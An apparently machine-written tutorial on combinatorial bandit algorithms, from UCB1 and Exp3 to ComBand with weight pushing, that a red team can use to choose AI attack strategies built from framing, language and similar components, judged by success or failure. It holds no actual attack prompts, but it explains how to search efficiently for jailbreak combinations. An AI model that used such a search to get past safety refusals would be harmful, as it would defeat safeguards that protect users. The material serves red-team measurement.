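# Combinatorial bandits for choosing red-team attack strategies from success-or-failure feedback

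## What does a red team have to decide, and what does it learn from each attempt?

Red teaming means attacking an AI system on purpose to find out what makes it misbehave. The attackers, or red team, send the system requests it ought to refuse, often reworded or disguised, and note which ones it complies with. Some red teams only want examples of failures, but others want to measure them, usually with an attack success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported one.

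*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this second kind of red teaming as measurement. The target is the AI model or system under test. The judge is a person or program that checks the target's response and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The success rate estimates an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates the rate for patients who weren't in the trial. A campaign also has a limited budget of attempts, because each one uses computing time and a judge's attention.

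"Success rate" can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. The two can differ greatly. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attack that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The algorithms that choose attacks from success-or-failure results mostly use the chance of success on a single attempt.

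### A million strategies from sixty components

An attack often combines several choices, such as how to frame the request and which language to write it in. We call each choice a slot, and each option for a slot a component. A strategy fills every slot with one component.

Suppose a strategy has six slots, with ten components to choose from for each. The red team has to prepare 60 components, which combine into 10⁶ strategies. Each further slot multiplies the count by ten, so twelve slots (120 components) would give a trillion. With six slots, a campaign of 10,000 attempts could try at most 1% of the strategies. A single attempt is also weak evidence about a strategy, because one that works one time in twenty will usually fail the first time.

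If we number the components from 1 to 60, with the first ten belonging to the first slot, the next ten to the second, and so on, we can write a strategy as a vector x with 60 entries, 1 for each component it uses and 0 for the rest. For example, the strategy that takes the third component in every slot has ones in positions 3, 13, 23, 33, 43 and 53. There are about 50 million ways to put six ones into 60 positions, but only a million of them follow the rule of one component per slot. *Regret in Online Combinatorial Optimization* (Audibert, Bubeck and Lugosi, 2012) uses the same notation for problems such as picking a route through a network, with d for the length of the vector (here 60) and m for the number of ones (here 6).

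Now write p(x) for the probability that the judge records a success when the red team makes one attempt with strategy x. Why a probability, and not a plain yes or no? Partly because language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same input can meet a refusal one time and compliance the next. The red team will also want to use a strategy on more than one test request, and some requests are harder than others. If it draws them at random from a fixed pool, p(x) is an average over the pool. (It is the probability of a *recorded* success, so any mistakes that the judge makes are in there too.)

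### The bandit problem

The red team does not know the values of p(x) in advance, so before each attempt it has to choose a strategy based on the results so far.

This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown and possibly different payouts, and must choose which arm to pull each time. For a red team, each strategy is an arm and each attempt is a pull. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), Thompson introduced the problem for clinical trials, where a doctor must pick a treatment for the next patient while still learning which treatment is best, and Robbins later gave it its modern form.

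On each attempt, a red team can use the strategy with the best record so far (exploitation), which tends to bring in successes now, or one it has rarely tried (exploration), which may reveal a better strategy for later. An attempt that serves one of these purposes often does little for the other.

Regret measures how well an algorithm handles this. Let x⋆ be the best strategy and xₜ the strategy used at attempt t. After T attempts the regret, as Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines it, is

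R(T) = T·p(x⋆) − Σₜ p(xₜ),

where the sum runs over all T attempts. In words, it is the number of successes that the red team could have expected from using the best strategy every time, minus the number that it could expect from the strategies it actually used. Say the best strategy succeeds 30% of the time and the average strategy 4%. Over 10,000 attempts the best one would bring about 3,000 successes, and picking at random would bring about 400, so random choice has a regret of 2,600. A real red team can't calculate its own regret, because it doesn't know p(x⋆). What theory can offer is a guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T, which means that the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero. All this supposes that the red team wants as many successes as possible, which is not every red team's goal.

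It also assumes that p(x) stays the same throughout the campaign. Bandit theory calls this the stochastic case, and a developer who freezes one version of a model for testing comes close to it. In the adversarial case, the success probabilities may change in any way from one attempt to the next, and regret compares the algorithm with the single strategy that would have done best over the whole run. The term "adversarial" is confusing here because the red team is normally the adversary. In bandit theory, the adversary is whatever sets the rewards, which in this setting means the target and the people who maintain it.

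*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) compares the adversarial case to a rigged casino whose owner sets each machine's payout before every play. An owner who ignores what the gambler does is called an "oblivious" adversary, and is similar to a developer who ships updates on a fixed timetable. An owner who adjusts the machines in response to the gambler is more like a developer who patches whatever worked yesterday. Regret is hard to interpret when the developer reacts this way, because it compares the red team's results with the successes a single fixed strategy would have had against the same patches. If the red team had used that strategy throughout, the developer would have made different patches, and those successes might never have happened.

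### Three rules for choosing an arm

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms. Arm 1 has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 attempts, arm 2 in 400 of 1,000, and arm 3 in two of five. A greedy rule, which always takes the arm with the best average, would pick arm 1 and probably go on picking it forever. Arm 3 could easily be better than arm 1, since five attempts are too few to estimate its success rate well, but arm 2 almost certainly isn't. Any exploring should therefore go to arm 3. A rule that explores by picking arms at random would try arm 2 as often as arm 3, wasting half of the exploratory attempts that don't go to arm 1.

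**Upper confidence bound** algorithms treat each arm as though it were as good as the evidence allows. One of them, UCB1, from *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002), gives each arm a score and picks the arm with the highest. In Slivkins's presentation, the score is the arm's average so far plus √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times the arm has been tried. The second term is a margin of error, and the arm's true success probability is very unlikely to differ from its average by more than that. An arm can score highly because it has done well or because it has had few attempts, and either is a reason to try it. With a budget of T = 10,000, the margin is 0.14 after 1,000 attempts and 1.92 after five. Arm 3 therefore scores 2.32, which is too high to be a probability but puts the arm far ahead. If arm 3 kept succeeding 40% of the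 time, UCB1 would keep choosing it until it reached about 160 attempts, and only then go back to arm 1.

**Thompson sampling** keeps a probability distribution for each arm's success rate, draws one value at random from each distribution, and picks the arm with the highest draw. For success-or-failure results, each arm starts with a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which treats all success rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each success adds one to the first number, and each failure adds one to the second. Arm 3, with two successes and three failures, has a wide distribution, Beta(3, 4), while arm 1 has a narrow one concentrated near 0.6, Beta(601, 401). Russo and colleagues give the chance of being picked as about 0.82 for arm 1, zero for arm 2 and 0.18 for arm 3. These are also the probabilities that each arm is the best one, given the results so far.

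| Arm | Successes / attempts | Average | UCB1 score (T = 10,000) | Chance under Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 / 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 400 / 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.54 | about 0 |
| 3 | 2 / 5 | 0.40 | 2.32 | 0.18 |

**Exp3.** Both of those rules rely on past results being a fair guide to future ones. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, dropped statistical assumptions about the arms. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that without such assumptions, a rule with no randomness can fail on every attempt. An adversary who can predict the rule's next choice makes that choice fail, and makes arm 1 or arm 2 succeed, whichever the rule isn't about to pick. One of those two arms would then have succeeded on at least half of the attempts.

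Exp3 gets around this by drawing its arm at random, with probabilities that it updates after each attempt. The propensity is the probability it gave to the arm it drew. When an attempt fails, Exp3 adds 1 divided by the propensity to that arm's running total of estimated losses. A success adds nothing, and the other arms' totals don't change. Dividing by the propensity corrects for the attempts on which Exp3 drew a different arm. If it draws an arm with probability one in five, a failure counts as five, so on average the total matches the number of failures the arm would have had if it had been tried every time. Exp3 then makes each arm's next probability proportional to exp(−ηL), where L is the arm's total and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

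The tallies in the table aren't enough to run Exp3, which also requires the propensity at each attempt. Suppose it has reached probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 for the three arms, with η = 0.0086, the theoretically recommended value for three arms and 10,000 attempts. A failure of arm 3 adds 5 to its total and lowers its probability from 0.2 to about 0.193. Exp3 adjusts this slowly partly because it assumes so little. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that its expected shortfall against the best single arm is at most √(2TK ln K) for K arms, which is about 257 successes here.

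With a million arms and the same 10,000 attempts, UCB1 runs out of budget before it makes an informed choice, because it starts by trying every arm once. Thompson sampling, with a separate Beta(1, 1) prior for each strategy, does hardly better. Among nearly a million draws for untried strategies, some will land extremely close to 1, and a strategy with 30 successes in 100 attempts will practically never beat them. The Exp3 bound is about 526,000 lost successes, which guarantees nothing for a campaign that can lose at most 10,000. The problem comes more from treating each strategy as unrelated to the rest than from the rules themselves. Two strategies may share five of their six components, but a result for one doesn't change the estimate for the other.

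### What one attempt reveals

To apply what it learns from one strategy to another, an algorithm has to learn about components. How easy that is depends on what the red team sees after an attempt. Consider the strategy that uses the third component in every slot, and suppose that every component has its own score at each attempt and that the strategy's result is the sum of its components' scores. Audibert and colleagues distinguish three cases of what the red team might see.

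With full information, the red team would see all 60 scores, including those of the 54 components it left out, and could work out how any of the million strategies would have done. With semi-bandit feedback, it would see six scores, one for each component it used. With full-bandit feedback (just "bandit" in their paper), it sees one number for the whole strategy. Similarly, a commuter trying out routes to work might know the delays on every road in the city, the time she spent on each road along her route, or only her total travel time.

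Red teams nearly always get one result for a whole attack, like the commuter whose stopwatch shows only her total time. The components of an attack reach the target together, and the judge looks at a single response, which doesn't show whether the language or the framing contributed to the result. By contrast, semi-bandit feedback arises when the parts of an action succeed or fail separately, as when a website shows a list of advertisements and records which ones a visitor clicked. Detailed logs might help a little, for instance by recording which safety filter stopped an attempt, but they describe the parts of the target, not the parts of the strategy. The red team can swap one component and try again, but that uses another attempt and again gives a single result for all six components. That result is also coarser than the commuter's, because the judge returns only a 0 or a 1, while her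 stopwatch shows a total in minutes.

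## How can one success or failure teach something about a million strategies?

One success or failure can teach something about a million strategies only if something connects them. Exp3's bound is useless when a million strategies are treated as separate arms, because it grows roughly as √(NT), where N is the number of strategies and T is the number of rounds.

A cleverer algorithm wouldn't do much better. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a lower bound on expected losses when one arm is good and all the others are equally bad. Suppose one strategy succeeds 95% of the time and the other 999,999 succeed 5% of the time. Their formula implies that, for any algorithm, at least one of the million strategies would be so hard to find, if it were the good one, that the red team should expect at least 7,960 fewer successes in 10,000 attempts than if it had used that strategy every time. If it never tried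 the good strategy, it should expect 9,000 fewer.

In the most extreme case, one strategy always works and the rest never do. Until the first success, every attempt fails, and each failure rules out one strategy and nothing else. The algorithm is then just going down a list in some order. If the working strategy is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, finding it takes about N/2 attempts on average, or 500,000, and a campaign of 10,000 attempts has a 1% chance of getting there. (If the strategy works only some of the time, the search takes longer still, because a failure no longer rules anything out.)

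### The additive model

Combinatorial bandits get around this by assuming that each component makes its own contribution to success. In the additive model, component i contributes a fixed amount θᵢ, and a strategy's success probability is the sum over the components it uses:

p(x) = θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₆₀x₆₀.

The red team now has 60 unknown numbers to learn about, where before it had a million.

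Suppose each slot has one good component, which adds 0.05 to a strategy's probability of success, and nine ordinary ones, which add 0.002 each. The best strategy uses all six good components and succeeds 30% of the time. The average strategy succeeds about 4% of the time, and a strategy with no good components succeeds 1.2% of the time.

Even an unlimited number of attempts could not determine all 60 contributions. Adding 0.01 to the contribution of every component in the first slot and subtracting 0.01 from that of every component in the second leaves each strategy's success probability unchanged, because every strategy uses exactly one component from each slot. There are five independent shifts of this kind, so the data can determine only 55 numbers. This doesn't matter, because the red team only needs to know how the components within a slot compare.

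Under the additive model, a strategy can't always succeed while all similar strategies fail. If a strategy always succeeds, replacing all six of its components can lower the success probability by at most 1 in total, so replacing just one lowers it by at most a sixth on average. The 54 strategies that differ from it in a single slot therefore succeed at least five times in six on average. As a red team gets close to the best strategy, its success rate will rise, and it can use that rise to guide its search. Real attack components may well interact, in which case the model is at best an approximation.

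### Six components in every attempt

Statisticians use the same idea in factorial experiments, which vary many factors at once. Suppose the red team picks its strategies uniformly at random for 10,000 attempts. On average it tries each strategy 0.01 times, but it uses each component about 1,000 times, because every attempt includes one of the ten components in each slot. To judge a component, the team can compare the success rate of the attempts that used it with the rates for the other nine components in the same slot. The other five slots vary at random whichever component is used, so their effects average out.

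In our example, about 84 of the 1,000 attempts with a good component would succeed, against about 36 of the 1,000 with an ordinary one. That difference of 48 is more than four times its standard deviation of about 11, so the red team would almost certainly identify the good component in all six slots. It would then know the best of the million strategies, even though there is a 99% chance that it has never tried that strategy.

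Changing one component at a time uses the same 10,000 attempts much less efficiently. The red team would need to test a baseline strategy and 54 variations on it, which would leave only about 180 attempts for each.

Purely random attempts lose about 2,600 successes. A bandit algorithm should shift towards the better components as evidence comes in, but once it does, the simple comparison becomes misleading. Suppose the algorithm starts to favour a certain framing and a certain language, and so often uses them together. Attempts with that framing will then do well partly because of the language. To estimate the effect of each component, the algorithm has to correct for the other components used with it.

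### ComBand, step by step

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, in *Combinatorial Bandits*, introduced an algorithm in 2009 that makes this correction. They called it ComBand and wrote it in terms of losses. Here we count successes, which only flips a sign. ComBand keeps a running total Sᵢ for each component, starting at zero, and at each attempt it does the following:

1. It gives each component the weight exp(ηSᵢ), and gives each strategy the product of its six components' weights. Dividing by the sum over all strategies turns these weights into probabilities ν(x).
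2. It mixes in some exploration. The propensity of strategy x is q(x) = (1 − γ)ν(x) + γμ(x), where μ is a fixed exploration distribution, usually uniform over all strategies.
3. It draws a strategy x with these propensities, tries it on the target, and records Y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
4. It computes a 60-by-60 matrix C. The entry in row i and column j is the probability, under q, that a strategy uses both component i and component j.
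5. It estimates all 60 contributions at once as θ̂ = Y C⁺x, and adds these estimates to the running totals.

The first step is Exp3's rule in another form. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so a strategy's probability is proportional to exp(ηS), where S is the sum of its components' totals. (Summing over a million strategies looks expensive, but dynamic programming can avoid it.)

The last two steps make the correction. C⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the co-occurrence matrix C, used because the five shifts that the data can't determine leave C without an ordinary inverse. Exp3 divides by a propensity to compensate for the attempts on which it chose another arm. Multiplying by C⁺ likewise compensates for the attempts that left a component out, and also accounts for components that tend to appear together.

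At the first attempt, every strategy is equally likely, so C has 1/10 on its diagonal, 1/100 for any two components from different slots, and 0 for two components from the same slot. If the attempt succeeds, the estimate is about 9.17 for each of the six components used and −0.83 for each of the other 54. Adding up the estimates for each strategy's six components shows how one success affects all million strategies. The last column uses η = 0.0034, the value that goes with Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's guarantee for 10,000 attempts, rescaled to outcomes between 0 and 1.

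| Components shared with the strategy tried | Number of strategies | Added to the strategy's total | Weight multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | +55 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 54 | +45 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1,215 | +35 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 14,580 | +25 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 98,415 | +15 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 354,294 | +5 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 531,441 | −5 | 0.98 |

If we treated each strategy as a separate arm, the same success would add 1,000,000 to the total of the strategy tried and nothing to any other.

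After a failure, Y = 0, so the estimate is zero and the totals don't change. A component that keeps failing falls behind because the totals of competing components go up. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's version counts losses, so only failures change the totals. Both versions are right on average, but counting successes is better when successes are rare. In our example, counting failures would give the estimates at least ten times the variance.

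### Why the estimate is right on average

A probability can't be 55, so an estimate of 55 is useful only if the estimates are correct on average. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that their estimate is unbiased when the algorithm observes the exact sum of the components' losses. A red team observes only a 0 or a 1, but the proof still works with a small change, which isn't in their paper and is given here.

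Take the history up to this attempt as given, so that q and C are fixed. If the algorithm draws x, the mean of Y is θ·x. Averaging over the draw as well gives

E[θ̂] = Σₓ q(x) (θ·x) C⁺x = C⁺ (Σₓ q(x) x xᵀ) θ = C⁺Cθ,

because the sum in brackets is the definition of C. If C had an inverse, C⁺C would cancel and leave θ. As it doesn't, take any permitted strategy y and look at the estimate of its success probability:

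E[y·θ̂] = yᵀC⁺Cθ = (CC⁺y)ᵀθ = yᵀθ = p(y).

The second equality holds because C and C⁺ are symmetric. The third uses a lemma from the original paper that CC⁺y = y for every strategy y the algorithm has some chance of drawing. The exploration in step 2 gives every strategy some chance of being drawn, so the lemma applies to them all. The estimate for every strategy is therefore right on average, even though the estimates for single components may be off by one of the undetermined shifts. Only the mean of Y matters here, so Y can be just 0 or 1. The additive model is necessary because without it the mean of Y isn't θ·x.

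Averaging also reduces the noise fairly quickly. After 10,000 uniformly random attempts, the average estimate for the best strategy in our example would be 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.022. The red team would need about 440 attempts with that strategy alone to measure its success rate as precisely.

### Why ComBand keeps exploring

As ComBand uses some components more often, it uses the others less, and the entries of C⁺ grow. If it used a component once in 1,000 attempts, a single success with that component could produce an estimate of around 1,000. The exploration in step 2 limits the size of these estimates by keeping every component in regular use.

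How much exploration helps depends on λ*, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the co-occurrence matrix under the exploration distribution alone. Roughly, λ* measures how often exploration gives information about the comparison it is worst at. With ten components per slot, the hardest comparison is between two components of the same slot, since only one random attempt in five uses either of them. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi analyze this structure as m games played in parallel, with R possible actions in each and only the total loss visible. They prove that λ* = 1/R under uniform exploration, so it is 0.1 here. For 10,000 attempts, their guarantee requires about one attempt in five to be pure exploration (γ ≈ 0.2).

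### The guarantee in numbers

Vu, Loiseau and Silva (2019), in *Combinatorial Bandits for Sequential Learning in Colonel Blotto Games*, used ComBand for a game in which players divide troops among battlefields. They state its guarantee for outcomes between 0 and 1. In our notation, with d components in all and m slots, the expected regret is at most

2√( [2m/(dλ*) + 1] · T · d · ln N ).

The proof relies on the mean of each outcome and on outcomes never exceeding 1, so the bound also covers outcomes of 0 or 1. In the running example, 2m/(dλ*) is 2 and ln N is 13.8.

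| Attempts | Bound on lost successes | Per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,974 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 31,539 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 99,736 | 0.10 |

For a campaign of 10,000 attempts, this guarantee is practically useless. It limits the red team's loss to 9,974 successes, when the loss could never exceed 10,000 anyway. The slightly smaller constant in the 2009 paper would lower the limit to about 8,100, which is hardly more useful. In our example, ComBand's bound doesn't beat choosing at random until about 150,000 attempts.

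Even so, ComBand needs only about a million attempts to guarantee an average loss of 0.1 per attempt, while Exp3, which treats the million strategies as unrelated arms, would need about 2.8 billion.

Much of the remaining loss comes from seeing only one result per attempt. If the red team could see a separate result for each slot, it could run six ordinary Exp3 bandits with ten arms each, and the bound at 10,000 attempts would be about 680 lost successes. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi attribute a factor of m, which is 6 here, to seeing only the total. The rest of the difference between the two bounds comes from their constants.

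### How the theory reached this bound

According to Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, Awerbuch and Kleinberg were the first to study the case where the algorithm sees only a total, in 2004. Their algorithm's regret grows as T^(2/3) against an oblivious adversary. It explored with a barycentric spanner, a small set of strategies that can be added and subtracted in limited amounts to build all the others. Dani, Hayes and Kakade then combined a spanner with exponential weights in Geometric Hedge, which reduced the growth to √T. With 100 times as many attempts, the bound on average regret per attempt falls by a factor of 10 when total regret grows as √T, but by a factor of only 4.6 when it grows as T^(2/3).

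ComBand is similar to Geometric Hedge, but it explores over all the strategies instead of a spanner. When λ* is large enough, this improves the bound by a factor of √d, which is nearly 8 with 60 components.

Uniform exploration suits slots and components because every component appears in the same share of strategies, but it can do badly elsewhere. In some networks, only a tiny fraction of the possible routes pass through a given road, which makes λ* very small. A later algorithm, Exp2 with John's exploration, finds the smallest ellipsoid that encloses all the strategies, viewed as points in space. It explores with the strategies that touch the ellipsoid's surface, because these are well spread out in every direction. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give its regret bound as 2√(3Td ln N), which does not depend on λ*. Here d counts only the dimensions that the data can determine, so it is 55 in the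 running example, and the bound at 10,000 attempts is about 9,550. *Combinatorial Bandits Revisited* (Combes, Talebi and colleagues, 2015) proposed an algorithm called CombEXP, whose regret grows in the same way for many kinds of strategy set and which needs less computation for some of them.

Audibert and colleagues showed that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below 0.02·m√(dT) when the total loss can be as large as m. Their proof hides one slightly better component in each slot. For outcomes between 0 and 1, we divide by m, which gives about 15 lost successes in 10,000 attempts, far below the upper bound of 9,974. The same researchers conjectured that the best achievable regret grows as m√(dT), in which case better algorithms were still to be found.

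Cohen, Hazan and Koren (2017) disproved the conjecture in *Tight Bounds for Bandit Combinatorial Optimization*. They proved that the best achievable regret grows as m^(3/2)√(dT), apart from logarithmic factors. ComBand and Exp2 already achieve this rate where their bounds apply, so only the constants and logarithmic factors can still be improved in the worst case. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the rate is √(mdT), or about 1,900 at 10,000 attempts, ignoring constants.

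### Learning without a useful guarantee

The bound is uninformative at 10,000 attempts, even though the random experiment above easily found the best strategy, because the bound has to hold for every set of contributions, even when an adversary changes them at each attempt. The experiment was easier because it had a fixed target and fairly large differences between components.

The red team would face a harder problem if strategies succeeded about half the time, when outcomes are noisiest, and the good component in each slot was better than its rivals by only 3 percentage points. After 1,000 attempts with each component, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a good component would often have a lower observed success rate than at least one of its nine rivals. The differences would still matter, because choosing at random in all six slots would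 give about 1,600 fewer successes over the campaign than always choosing the good components. That loss is roughly the size of Cohen and colleagues' rate and far below ComBand's bound of 9,974, which suggests that the bound is quite loose.

Other guarantees depend on how much the arms' rewards differ. *Top-k Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2019) gives an algorithm for choosing any k of n arms when it sees only their total reward. For fixed reward distributions, its regret grows as log T, with a constant that depends on those distributions. Going from 10,000 attempts to a million raises such a bound by half, whereas a √T bound rises tenfold. The result doesn't carry over directly to a red team that must pick one component per slot, but it shows that one number per attempt can be enough for fast learning when the target doesn't change.

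The settings that come with a worst-case guarantee can also make an algorithm learn slowly. In our example, a good component's total grows faster than an ordinary one's by 0.048 per attempt on average, or 480 over the whole campaign. With η = 0.0034, the good component finishes with about five times the weight of each rival. By then, ComBand would use it in roughly 31% of attempts and succeed about 10% of the time. A rough calculation gives ComBand 660 successes over the campaign, compared with about 400 for random choice and 3,000 for the best strategy.

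The same data would justify favoring successful components much more strongly. If the red team picked strategies at random for the first 5,000 attempts, then combined the components with the best success rate in each slot and used that strategy for the rest of the campaign, it would have about a 95% chance of getting all six slots right and could expect about 1,700 successes. A larger η would also make ComBand favor successful components more strongly, but the red team would lose the guarantee, which is very weak at 10,000 attempts anyway.

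## How does dynamic programming avoid listing every strategy?

On every attempt, ComBand must draw a strategy with probability proportional to its weight, then work out how often each pair of components occurs together. The direct way to do either is to go through every strategy. A computer can do that for a million strategies, though repeating it 10,000 times would be slow. With twelve slots there are a trillion strategies, and storing an eight-byte weight for each would take eight terabytes.

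ComBand can avoid the list because a strategy's weight is the product of its components' weights. If any component can go with any other, that fact is enough. Multiply out

(w₁ + … + w₁₀)(w₁₁ + … + w₂₀) … (w₅₁ + … + w₆₀)

and every strategy's weight appears exactly once. The total over a million strategies therefore takes 54 additions and five multiplications. To draw a strategy, the algorithm picks a component in each slot separately, with probability equal to the component's weight divided by the total for its slot.

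When exploring, ComBand must toss one coin for the whole strategy and, with probability γ, fill all six slots uniformly at random. Tossing a separate coin for each slot would give different propensities. If the weights alone would pick two components from different slots with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, the components occur together with probability (1 − γ)pᵢpⱼ + γ/100. This formula gives the probability directly, so the running example doesn't need dynamic programming.

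Dynamic programming becomes useful when rules restrict which combinations the red team can use. Two components may be incompatible, their order may matter, a strategy may have a limit on its total length, or some strategies may use fewer components than others. The choices for the slots then depend on each other, and the product above counts strategies that aren't allowed.

### Strategies as paths

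In one example, three slots, A, B and C, have two components each. A2 and B2 can't go together, which leaves six strategies. B1 has weight 2 and every other component has weight 1.

| Strategy | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A1, B1, C1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| A1, B1, C2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| A1, B2, C1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A1, B2, C2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A2, B1, C1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| A2, B1, C2 | 2 | 0.2 |

The weights add up to 10, and the strategies with A1 account for 6 of that, so the algorithm should draw A1 with probability 0.6.

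We can get this answer without the table by drawing the strategies as paths through a directed acyclic graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges) that never form a loop. Each edge stands for choosing a component. From the start, A1 and A2 lead to different nodes because the choice affects what can come next. The node after A1 has edges for B1 and B2, and the node after A2 has an edge for B1 only. These three edges lead to the same node, since the earlier choices no longer affect what can come next. From there, C1 and C2 both lead to the end. The graph has five nodes and seven edges, and each of its six paths from start to end is a permitted strategy.

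In general, a node has to record whatever later rules depend on. If it records anything more, the graph is larger than necessary.

### Weight pushing

Vu and colleagues, whose troop-allocation game appeared earlier, use a technique called weight pushing to run ComBand on such a graph. It starts with a backward pass, which gives each node the total weight of all the ways to get from there to the end:

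- The end gets 1.
- The node before slot C gets 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2.
- The node after A1 gets 2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 6, from B1 and B2.
- The node after A2 gets 2 × 2 = 4, from B1 alone.
- The start gets 1 × 6 + 1 × 4 = 10.

A forward pass then draws the strategy. At each node, the algorithm picks an edge with probability equal to the edge's weight times the total at its far end, divided by the total at the current node. It picks A1 with probability 1 × 6/10 = 0.6, then B1 with probability 2 × 2/6 = 2/3, then C1 with probability 1/2. The product is 0.2, which matches the table. The match is exact for any graph of this kind because each intermediate total appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. These totals cancel, leaving the path's weight divided by the overall total.

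A1 should be picked more often than A2 because it leaves more options open. Choosing between them by their own weights, and then choosing among whatever is still allowed, would pick A1 only half the time. Filling the slots independently and starting again whenever the result breaks a rule gives the right probabilities, but with strict rules it may throw away nearly every draw, and it doesn't supply the co-occurrence matrix.

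According to *Online Dynamic Programming* (Rahmanian and Warmuth, 2017), Takimoto and Warmuth found an efficient way to run exponential weights on paths in the easier setting where the algorithm sees the loss on every edge. Their version rescales the edge weights after each round so that the weights leaving any node add up to 1. In our example, the new weights would be 0.6 and 0.4 for slot A, 2/3 and 1/3 after A1, 1 after A2, and 1/2 each for slot C. The forward pass uses these same probabilities, so drawing the next path is easy. Rahmanian and Warmuth extended the method to problems such as finding a good search tree, where each decision splits the problem into several smaller ones, so a solution branches instead of following a single path.

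The backward pass can also find the permitted strategy with the highest estimated success probability, which a red team could do at the end of a campaign. The algorithm adds up the estimated contributions along each path and keeps the largest total at each node instead of summing over paths.

### The co-occurrence matrix

For two edges on the same path, the probability of using both is the product of five numbers divided by the total weight of all paths. The five numbers are the total weight of the routes from the start to the first edge, the first edge's weight, the total weight of the routes between the two edges, the second edge's weight, and the total weight of the routes from the second edge to the end. For A1 followed by B1, this gives 1 × 1 × 1 × 2 × 2/10 = 0.4.

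B1 sits on two edges, one after A1 and one after A2, so its probability is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If the slots were independent, A1 and B1 would occur together with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The rule against combining A2 with B2 lowers this probability to 0.4, and ComBand's matrix has to correct for the difference.

(Vu and colleagues treat every edge as a separate unknown. Here that would let B1 contribute one amount after A1 and another after A2, which is a way of enlarging the graph to allow for interactions.)

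For the exploration part, the algorithm repeats the calculation with every weight set to 1 and mixes the two matrices in the proportions 1 − γ and γ. Computing the matrix takes time proportional to the square of the number of edges, however many paths there are. Inverting it takes longer, roughly in proportion to the cube of its width with ordinary methods, but is still fast for 60 components.

### How large the graph gets

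The number of edges needed depends on how much information each node must store. If the six slots of the running example had rules only between neighboring slots, each node would need to store only the latest component, and 510 edges would be enough. With twelve slots, 1,110 edges would represent up to a trillion strategies.

If strategies have a budget, each node must record the slot and the total used so far. Suppose the ten components in each slot use 0 to 9 units and a strategy may use at most 20. The graph then has 767 edges and represents 182,197 permitted strategies. Vu and colleagues' game has the same structure, with troops as the budget. There are about 20 million ways to divide ten troops among 20 battlefields, but their graph has only 1,210 edges.

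The graph can be much larger when the order of components matters. If a strategy is a sequence of six different components out of ten, each node has to record the set of components already used. The graph then has 848 nodes and 3,820 edges, still far fewer than the 151,200 possible sequences. With 60 components to choose from, it would have about 56 million nodes.

The graph can easily represent strategies of different lengths, since an edge can skip slots or go straight to the end, but these strategies can make uniform exploration very inefficient. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) gives an example with 2ⁿ long paths and a single one-edge path, which is the best. CombEXP, the faster relative of ComBand mentioned earlier, starts by spreading its probability evenly over paths, so with high probability it takes a number of rounds exponential in n to find the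 short one. A red team with a million six-component strategies and one good single-component strategy would have the same problem.

One remedy is to explore with unequal edge weights. Vu and colleagues search for weights that increase λ*, which determines how informative ComBand's exploration is. Weight pushing can sample from the resulting distribution as easily as from the uniform one. In simulations where only one allocation did well, the unequal weights reduced regret over 100,000 rounds by 28% with six battlefields and three troops, and by 38% with ten battlefields and five troops.

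### Kernels

Weight pushing needs a graph, but ComBand needs only totals. *Efficient Kernelized Learning in Polyhedral Games Beyond Full-Information* (Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compute everything else from a function, called a kernel, that returns the total weight of all permitted strategies.

To find the probability of a component, we set its weight to zero and see what fraction of the total disappears. In the three-slot example, the total is 10. Without A1 it is 4, so A1 has probability 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Without B1 it is 2, and without both it is 0, because the only strategies left would combine A2 with B2. The probability that a strategy uses both A1 and B1 is therefore 1 − (4 + 2 − 0)/10 = 0.4, as before.

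Doing this for every pair of d components takes d² + 1 kernel evaluations, or 3,601 for 60 components. Drawing a strategy takes about d more evaluations, because the algorithm decides whether to include each component in turn, given its earlier decisions.

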